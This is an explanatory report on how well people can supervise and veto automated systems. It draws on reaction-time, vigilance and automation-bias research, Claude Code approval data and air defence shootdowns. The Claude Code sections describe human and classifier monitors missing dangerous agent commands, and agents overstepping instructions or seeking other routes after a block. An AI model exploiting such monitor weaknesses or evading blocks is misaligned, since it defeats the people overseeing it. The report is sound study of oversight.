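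The researchers measured the time from the alert to the first command that the pilot sent to the drone. The screen let pilots focus on only one drone at a time, so they recorded whether the threatened drone was the one in focus. The average times in seconds were:

| Situation | One drone | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threat, drone in focus | 12.3 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| One threat, drone not in focus | – | 14.3 | 15.5 |
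| Two threats at once, drone in focus | 14.2 | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Two threats at once, drone not in focus | – | 30.5 | 28.1 |

Adding drones made little difference as long as only one was in trouble. When two were in trouble at once, pilots took more than ten seconds longer to get to the one they weren't focused on, probably because they dealt with the one in front of them first. The same queueing problem limits how many vetoes one supervisor can handle.

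The long waits did little harm because double threats always began with a corrective alert, 55 seconds ahead. A response that took 28 to 30 seconds would have come too late for a 25-second warning. The pilots responded faster to warnings, in 9 to 11 seconds compared with 16 to 17 for corrective alerts. Urgency probably explains some of the difference, but pilots who got a warning also did not have to ask for permission. If a supervisor has to consult somebody before using a veto, estimates of the response time should include the consultation.

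Across all the sessions, pilots let another aircraft get too close only three times through their own fault, and just one of those was because they were too slow. However, the researchers excluded the data of one pilot who was extremely slow and often failed to keep enough distance. This makes the averages cleaner, but a similar pilot may well be on duty one day.

Pilots coped with five drones partly by neglecting less urgent work. Their drones circled over assigned areas 211 seconds too long on average, compared with 16 seconds when they had one drone. Their workload ratings more than doubled, and one pilot called five drones "definitely the workload max".

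### Surprise and lost understanding

Most response times measured in laboratories come from people who know that something is about to happen. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were about one second faster the second time they had to take over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Most of the studies tested each person under several conditions, so their averages include many people who had already practised. A supervisor will probably take longer to respond to their first real emergency.

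People also take over more slowly if they were doing something else. Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.3 seconds to the takeover time, and closing their eyes added 1.2 seconds, though few studies tested closed eyes.

Drivers are often physically ready to take over before they understand the situation. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that traffic hardly affects how long drivers take to get ready to steer or brake, but does affect how long they take to make their first deliberate action. In one experiment, young drivers took 2.6 seconds to make that first action in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic, where they had more to look at before they could act safely. A supervisor may likewise be ready to intervene long before knowing whether to do so.

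There is much less evidence on what happens after hours of passive watching. Zhang and colleagues could not include the length of the automated drive in their analysis because studies often failed to report it. For a job with long quiet shifts, designers should run timed tests near the end of a shift, without telling the supervisors when to expect them.

### What alarms, displays and training can shorten

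In the few studies that compared types of alert, drivers took back control about 1.4 seconds sooner when the alert included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. But a system can only raise an alarm about a problem it can detect. In the NASA simulation, software could calculate from positions and speeds that two aircraft were converging. Software has more difficulty detecting that a drone has mistaken a school bus for a military truck, because the drone would not make that mistake if its software could tell them apart. An independent sensor might catch some of these mistakes.

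Without an alarm, an error can go unnoticed indefinitely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an AI agent at the software company Lovable that wrote a login check backwards, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the publishing process caught the error, and more than 170 applications went out with it.

Displays save time when they show what the machine is about to do or where the evidence is. In the robot experiment, screens on the robot's head that showed what it was looking at cut the average stopping time from 5.5 to 4.7 seconds. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI tool that pointed them to the relevant passages worked 24% to 34% faster and made fewer mistakes. Even with that gain, a judgement that takes 30 seconds would still take about 20.

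Training works best for problems people can rehearse. A supervisor who has seen a fault many times can recognise it and respond almost automatically, as Hick's participants did with the lamps. Training helps much less with an error nobody foresaw, because the supervisor still has to look at the evidence and think.

### Times by task

Before running their own tests, designers can use the table below to rule out vetoes that supervisors clearly could not make in time. They should start with the task most like the supervisor's and allow much more than the average time listed for it. One second is enough time for a supervisor to give a rehearsed response to an unmistakable signal, but not to weigh evidence.

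| Task | Typical time | Spread or slow cases | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button when a signal appears | 0.23 s | Varies by 0.04 s within a person; 3% missed | Signal expected within two seconds; always the same response |
| Choose between two buttons | 0.55 s | Varies by 0.16 s within a person; 6.5% wrong, 2.7% missed | Four known letters; practised rule |
| Take over an automated car | 2.7 s | Averages from 0.7 to 19.8 s, depending on conditions | Mostly simulators; usually an alert; people who never responded left out |
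| Say "stop" to a robot that takes the wrong object | 4.7 to 5.5 s | Standard deviation 1.9 to 2.8 s | Timed from the start of the robot's task; frequent errors; one robot |
| Turn a drone away from one approaching aircraft | 12 to 16 s | One very slow pilot left out | Alert 25 or 55 s ahead; one to five drones |
| Do the same for a drone not in focus while another is also in danger | 28 to 30 s | One very slow pilot left out | Alert 55 s ahead; three or five drones |
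| Estimate a probability from known causes and effects | 5.5 to 23 s | Less accurate with a six-second deadline | Causes and effects learned beforehand |
| Judge whether a text is true | 34 s (median) | 17% took a minute or more | About 70% of answers right |

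## How closely people watch a system that is usually right

In most reaction-time experiments, people watch a screen for something they know is coming, whereas the supervisor of a reliable machine may wait weeks for a problem. Psychologists have described three ways checking suffers under those conditions. Attention fades during a watch. People with other work to do check a dependable machine less than its real error rate warrants, which is called *automation complacency*. People also follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking the evidence themselves, which is called *automation bias*. Any of these can lead a supervisor not to veto an action that should be stopped, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

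### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. The operators were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. They worked eight-hour shifts, according to a short history of the field by Noyes.

Mackworth's *clock test* was a simplified monitoring task. A pointer moved around a blank dial in one-second steps, and participants had to report when it jumped two steps at once. This happened about a dozen times every half hour, or about once in 150 movements. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind. In many later experiments, the decline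 was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

People also miss many signals before they tire. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University in Canada, plots results from three laboratories where signals appeared about 30 times an hour. In one, participants detected about 85% of signals at the start and 75% by the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to just above 50%. Even fresh participants therefore missed about 15% to 30% of signals.

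The evidence is mixed on whether people should watch a screen for no more than half an hour. When one experimenter had people watch three displays at once, their performance dropped from the first signal. Other experimenters used between 6 and 36 sources and saw little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

Watching is also hard work, even when sitting still. Grier et al. (2003) attribute missed signals to the drain of prolonged effort, and cite studies in which people became restless, tired and sleepy during a watch and developed headaches. A supervisor who has watched for hours without intervening may therefore be in poor shape to act.

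Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick signals out of noise, separates two causes of a miss. A person may have become worse at telling a signal from the background (lower sensitivity), or may need more convincing before reporting one (a stricter criterion). If people report fewer real signals and also raise fewer false alarms, they have probably become stricter. Many experiments show this pattern, perhaps because participants learn how rare the signals are. *The vigilance decrement* adds a simpler possibility, that people stop looking for a while, which would also reduce both correct reports and false alarms.

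Whether a better display helps depends on why the supervisor misses problems. Clearer symbols should help a supervisor whose sensitivity has dropped, but they do much less for one who no longer expects anything to go wrong, and nothing for one who isn't looking at the display.

### Rare errors and fast streams

People miss more signals when signals are rare. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun in which participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. The higher the share, the more often people reported a larger disk, whether or not there was one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in 2005 when people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when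 half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

A drill with many errors will therefore overstate how well a supervisor will catch them in real operation. Someone who catches 80% of the bad actions in a drill where one action in ten is bad will probably catch a smaller share when the real rate is one in a thousand.

People detect signals more slowly and less accurately as the number of harmless events per minute rises, even when the proportion of signals stays the same. Irregular timing makes this worse, because people can no longer rest their eyes between events. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that several researchers consider the event rate the most powerful influence of all. Calculations that assume a supervisor is equally accurate at every event rate therefore overestimate the supervisor's capacity. Adding drones would leave less time for each judgement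 and probably make each judgement worse.

### Complacency: leaving it to the machine

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied people who had other work to do besides watching, unlike those in the clock test. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They kept it on course by hand and managed the fuel, while a program monitored the aircraft's systems and dealt with malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the program missed.

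For some participants the program caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For the others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the changeable program detected 82% of its failures, while people with the constant one detected 33%. The constant group included people whose program caught only about 56% of malfunctions, so predictability seems to have impaired detection more than high reliability did.

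The researchers then removed the other tasks. When monitoring was their only job, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the program was. Complacency therefore differs from fading attention in that it depends on competition between tasks, and a designer can test for it by taking the other tasks away.

A dedicated monitor is only part of the answer. The simulated aircraft had 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, so even the better program missed a dozen per hour. A supervisor whose machine fails once a month has far less reason to keep looking, and after half an hour also becomes worse at noticing failures, as Mackworth found.

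### Automation bias: taking the machine's word

A supervisor can be alert and watching the screen and still defer to the machine. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with 80 students in another flight simulation. Some students had only gauges, which were always right. The others also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses, and was usually but not always right.

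On six occasions the aid failed to flag an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid noticed 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. Missing something because the machine did not flag it is an *omission error*. On six other occasions the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, and the students made a *commission error* by following it about 65% of the time.

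Professionals make these errors too. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed 25 airline pilots a false engine-fire message that the other instruments did not support. Pilots shut down the healthy engine, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. In 2003, Patriot missile crews faced a similar but much harder decision, with only seconds to question the system's label for an incoming aircraft.

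For a human on the loop, both kinds of error can look the same from outside, because in each case the supervisor does nothing and the machine goes ahead. A log of vetoes therefore can't distinguish them, but a record of which evidence the supervisor opened, and for how long, gives some indication of which error occurred.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that these problems follow from the way engineers divide up the work. They automate what they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave people the rest. That includes watching for failures, which people do badly, and taking over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work, but people kept up their skill by doing the routine work that is now automated. Bainbridge concluded that the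 most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

Another of Bainbridge's ironies applies directly to the veto. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, a person cannot check in real time whether it is deciding correctly. The person can only judge, at a higher level, whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge was writing mostly about process plants, but a trading desk with thousands of orders per minute has the same problem.

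Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested for this loss of understanding in a 1995 experiment. People did a navigation task with an expert system at one of several levels of control, which ranged from making every decision themselves to having the system act alone. At one level in between, the system acted unless they vetoed it, which is human-on-the-loop supervision. When the system failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. They had seen the same information as the others, so Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference to the change from active to passive processing. Intermediate levels did less harm, which gives some support to keeping people involved in decisions rather than having them only watch.

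### Is "complacency" a fair description?

Some researchers reject the term "complacency". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes them when it questions whether the word explains anything. They argue that someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them all the time, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss something. An operator is complacent only if they looked less often than an ideal observer would have.

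A simple model shows how rarely that might be. Suppose each check costs k, because it takes the supervisor away from other work, and an unnoticed fault costs h per second. Faults occur every m seconds on average, and a check always reveals one. If the supervisor checks every T seconds, a fault runs for T/2 seconds on average before anyone notices, so

cost per second = k/T + h × T/(2m)

and the cheapest interval is

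T = √(2 × k × m/h)

Suppose a check costs $1, a fault costs $2 per second until it is caught, and a fault occurs about every 10,000 seconds, or roughly every three hours. Checking every 100 seconds then minimizes the total cost. If engineers make faults 100 times rarer, the best interval becomes 1,000 seconds, so the supervisor is right to check a tenth as often. But the average fault then runs ten times as long and does $1,000 of damage instead of $100. An investigator who sees only that one fault might well blame complacency.

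Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, called complacency a folk model, a piece of everyday psychology presented as science. They argued that the concept replaces one label with another without breaking it down into things anyone can measure, that nobody can prove it false, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for. For example, an investigator may explain a missed warning by the operator's complacency and then cite the missed warning as evidence of that complacency. They proposed studying what people do and speculating less about their states of mind. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, traced the wider problem to the habit of treating people as components of a system, an analogy borrowed from mechanics.

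*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the main authority on the other side. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found that complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. In their view the two overlap, and attention is central to both.

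The claim that complacency cannot be falsified seems too strong for the 1993 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues measured detection and found that the effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. They could also have found no effect when participants had other tasks too. Moray's objection is harder to answer, because poor detection alone does not show that people checked the automation too rarely. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses it by calculating the best monitoring strategy for a similar flight simulation, which was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation fell short of that strategy, but this is weak evidence about a control room where the trade-offs are different.

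Both sides accept that people look less at a machine they have come to rely on, but their dispute over why affects what a designer should do. If the cause is a careless attitude, an employer might hope to select or discipline better supervisors. If the supervisor is dividing attention sensibly, discipline will achieve little, and the designer has to make checks easier, remove competing tasks or stop relying on checks. The dispute is also a reason to record the interval between looks, which can be measured, rather than a judgment of whether the supervisor was attentive, which is open to argument.

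The interval between glances can determine whether a veto exists only on paper. If bad actions stay visible for ten seconds and the supervisor glances at the screen every 100 seconds, the supervisor will see at most one bad action in ten before it takes effect. With a glance every 1,000 seconds, that falls to one in a hundred. An interval that is reasonable for limiting a continuing fault can be far too long for vetoing single actions.

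### What users of AI agents approve

Software developers who use AI agents have recently become a large source of evidence. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, lets a model edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Its original default mode asked for permission before such steps, which put the user in the loop. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which attributes this to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

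A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97% of the commands are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. A better clue is Anthropic's finding that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Part of that gap may be because people have more opinions about plans, or because plans are wrong more often. Still, it shows that users who approve nearly every command are willing to reject plans.

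Anthropic also ran a controlled test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its *classifier*, an AI model that reviews each action and blocks the risky ones, and it stopped 937, or 89%. The results combine as follows:

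| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers added almost nothing to the classifier's protection. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot. A human reviewer can't be counted as an independent second layer of protection without checking whether the reviewer and the classifier miss the same things.

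Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This is some evidence for the kind of decline that Turan's simulation of an overloaded reviewer had assumed. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may include more people who click through quickly.

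The 13.6% figure may not apply to human oversight in general. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making it the default. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how much harmless work either reviewer would have stopped. But even if developers who care about their code caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half of them.

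Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already, at some point, switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users had given up the veto formally as well as in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier-based mode as an option in March, and the mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August.

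### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Developers change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By 750 sessions the share is above 40%, as Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports. Yet Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that the agent does between messages from the user.)

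Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see something they want to change, which means they have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

This is the most encouraging evidence that people can supervise a reliable system without approving each step, but it is weaker than it looks. An interruption may mean that the user caught a dangerous action, or only that they thought of a better file name. A turn can also contain many actions, and the longest turns now run for more than 45 minutes, so experienced users could interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. People who reach 750 sessions are probably those for whom the tool works well. The evidence does not include the share of bad actions that experienced users interrupt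 in time.

Unlike most supervisors of weapons and trading systems, developers can also usually undo an edit, so they can still fix a mistake they notice after it happens.

### Breaks and changes of control

Telling people to concentrate is the easiest remedy, but it had no effect when Mackworth tried it. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which people's accuracy and speed held up much better when they were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes.

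Employers can provide such breaks by rotating staff. But the person coming on duty will be a poor judge of the machine's actions until they find out what it has been doing, so changeovers should not fall in busy periods. A rested supervisor may also accept the machine's recommendations as readily as a tired one. Adding a second person does not reliably prevent this either, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams.

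Another approach is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss this as *adaptive automation*, in which the division of work changes during operation. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested it in 1996 with the flight simulation. All groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards caught significantly more failures than those whose task had stayed automated.

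Having people take over the task for short periods is one of the better-supported remedies for complacency, but it requires a task that people can do by hand. A driver can steer for ten minutes, but nobody can place orders at the speed of a trading program. A person who flies one drone out of a hundred learns little about what the other 99 are doing.

### Practice with failures

People who have seen a machine fail check it more than people who have only been told that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced missed alarms, while the others were only warned that failures could occur. The first group later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors.

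The experience did not make them more careful about the system's diagnoses, and they made as many commission errors as the others. The study is small, but it suggests that people learn about the specific failure they have seen. A training programme should therefore include wrong recommendations as well as missing alarms.

Planted faults can continue that training on the job. The supervisor sees errors more often and, because planted faults have a known right answer, unlike most real errors, can also get the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's participants. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals kept detecting more of them after signals became rare. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with full feedback, helped searchers in later periods when targets were rare and there was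 no feedback.

The method has its own risks on a live system. A supervisor may stop a real action in the belief that it is a test, or dismiss a real fault for the same reason. The planted fault also has to resemble the faults that matter, or people will simply become good at spotting plants. (Planted faults can serve as an acceptance test too, but a test measures performance and does not need to improve it.)

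### Fewer alarms and useful explanations

An alarm can regain a supervisor's wandering attention, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more when a signal is both visible and audible. But people learn to dismiss alarms when there are too many. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode a long list of pop-up warnings and sent a hugely oversized order to the market.

The first version of Anthropic's classifier reduced false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. A fast filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage re-examined everything the filter had flagged, which cut that rate to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Most blocked actions never reach the user, because the agent first looks for another way to do the job.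 It turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on what people would have done with the extra 810 alarms. The test with 1,053 testers suggests they would have dismissed most of them. But Anthropic itself warns that the classifier does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Explanations do not reliably prevent overreliance on a system. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people accepted an AI system's recommendations more often when it explained them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make an answer much easier to check. For example, an image with the turret marked lets a supervisor check whether the target is a tank, while a paragraph explaining why it is a tank mainly makes the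 claim more persuasive.

Anthropic took a similar precaution with its software reviewer. The reviewer, a classifier, receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanation of them, because a plausible justification could lead it to approve something dangerous. When engineers restored the agent's messages and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on the test of overstepped instructions.

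The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests a way to improve supervision without anyone watching more closely. Supervisors can be given fewer decisions, at moments when they have time to think, about choices large enough for them to have an opinion. They have minutes to review a plan but may have only seconds to veto an action, and rejecting one plan can prevent hundreds of bad actions. Reviewing a plan offers no protection once the machine departs from it.

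## Air defence: supervising weapons that fire within seconds

Air defence has the longest record of people supervising weapons that can fire by themselves. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the push to automate it began with the Japanese kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and grew with the threat of atomic bombers. By about 1980 the US Navy had a gun that could find and shoot at a missile without human help. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) cites a count of at least thirty countries that had such supervised defences by 2015. Crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft by mistake. In two of the best-documented cases, they had one minute in one and four minutes in the other to decide, so lack of time was not the whole problem.

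### From detection to firing

Air defence systems go through roughly the same steps. A radar detects an object. A computer works out its course and speed and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a missile. The system also sends an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. Then a person or the computer gives the order to fire.

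Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that serves as a ship's last defence. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the system does everything, including checking whether it has destroyed the target. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives the gun's range as a couple of miles and the speed of supersonic anti-ship missiles as half a mile to a mile per second. Such a missile crosses the gun's range in two to four seconds. The crew may have seen it earlier on the ship's other radars and already decided whether to fire. If not, they have time for a rehearsed button press at most.

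Aegis connects a warship's radars, computers and longer-range missiles. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, operators select the weapon, and the process from detection to engagement takes seconds. Aegis can also fire without approval when an attack comes too fast for operators to respond. *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, an entry in an anonymous online catalogue (artificial-weapons.pages.dev), calls this mode "Auto Special". The entry is a weak source, and it wrongly blames an autonomous weapon for the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner, which was the crew's decision.

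Patriot is the US Army's land-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, so a veto is still possible after launch.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But crews needed the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army grew to rely on it.

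| Weapon | Fires only with approval | Fires unless stopped | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Manual mode | Automatic mode | 2 to 4 seconds for a supersonic missile to cross the gun's range |
| Aegis | Operators select the weapon and order the launch | Automatic mode for very fast attacks | About 4 minutes in the 1988 airliner case |
| Patriot | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode | About 1 minute in the 2003 Tornado case |

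### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. As one of them began its descent, the computer of a US Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed a missile coming directly at them, and they got no reply to their identification friend or foe (IFF) query. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

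The British board found problems that long predated that minute. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had no codes for a second type of IFF that might have identified the plane. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

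Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. But the crew had no way to know that, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. US Central Command blamed the transponder failure and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

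A minute is about four times as long as NASA's drone pilots typically took to respond to a collision alert, so the crew could have issued a veto in time, but they had no evidence contradicting the label on their screen. Designers would have helped the crew more by adding a second source of information than by making the stop button faster.

It is hard to say whether this crew was in the loop or on it. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that the distinction can disappear in practice, because when a system works at machine speed, an operator who formally has to approve an attack really has only a short time to veto it.

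### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shooting, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley reports that they told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

In April this arrangement failed as follows:

1. A Patriot radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft.
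2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare for a possible launch.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, but there was a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed it and killed the pilot.

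Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. Extra people help little if they all rely on the same false track.

The standby order was meant to put a person back in the loop, but it made readying a launcher and approving a shot the same action. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and a case of hindsight bias, since the crews had acted as they were trained.

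The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. In Hawley's view, this put Patriot out of action, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so the rule was never tested.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did well against the ballistic missiles it was there to stop. The Defense Science Board found that crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, within reach of some 60 Patriot units.

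Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the war shot down friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18% rate unacceptable, although two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000. On these figures, the only target that a Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, which had been misidentified.

The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol, but thought it a poor match for a war with over 4,000 friendly sorties per enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also found that the main identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

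Hawley is less hopeful about what operators can do. After the shootings, an Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers, in effect, that people are very bad at this, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. The Army started teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

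### USS Vincennes

Leaving more of the decision to people, the obvious response to the Patriot shootings, would not rule out fatal mistakes. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter, although their computer had the right data. They fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on the airliner.

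According to Ding, the official investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing. But the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

The Navy's investigators attributed this mainly to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit. Ding puts more weight on the display, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to calculate the change between altitude readings from different moments in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had argued unsuccessfully during development for an indicator showing the direction of altitude change.

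A change in track numbers may also have misled the crew. According to one reconstruction, the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have got the altitude of a descending aircraft. The crew may instead have mistaken the airliner's shrinking distance for its altitude.

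Ding blames both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootings on the way the Pentagon buys software, which lets operators comment only when it is too late to change the design. Ding's evidence is three American accidents and one success, a tool for planning flights, which is not enough to prove a general theory. Ding is more convincing about the display on the Vincennes. A simple indicator of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have spared the crew from having to work it out during combat.

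In 1988 the crew misread correct computer output, while in 2003 the crews believed output that was wrong. A rule of always trusting either the computer or the crew would have left one of these problems in place.

### Do operators have an impossible job?

Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems and examined failures involving four of them in detail. They conclude that automation has left people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The computer performs most of the tasks, and the operator has only moments to judge whether it got everything right. They add that armed forces have come to treat this as normal without openly debating it, even as diplomats at the United Nations discuss how to guarantee "meaningful human control" over future weapons.

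Bode and Watts think an operator needs to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its decisions. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. But Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so these cases cannot show how often operators prevent a wrong shot.

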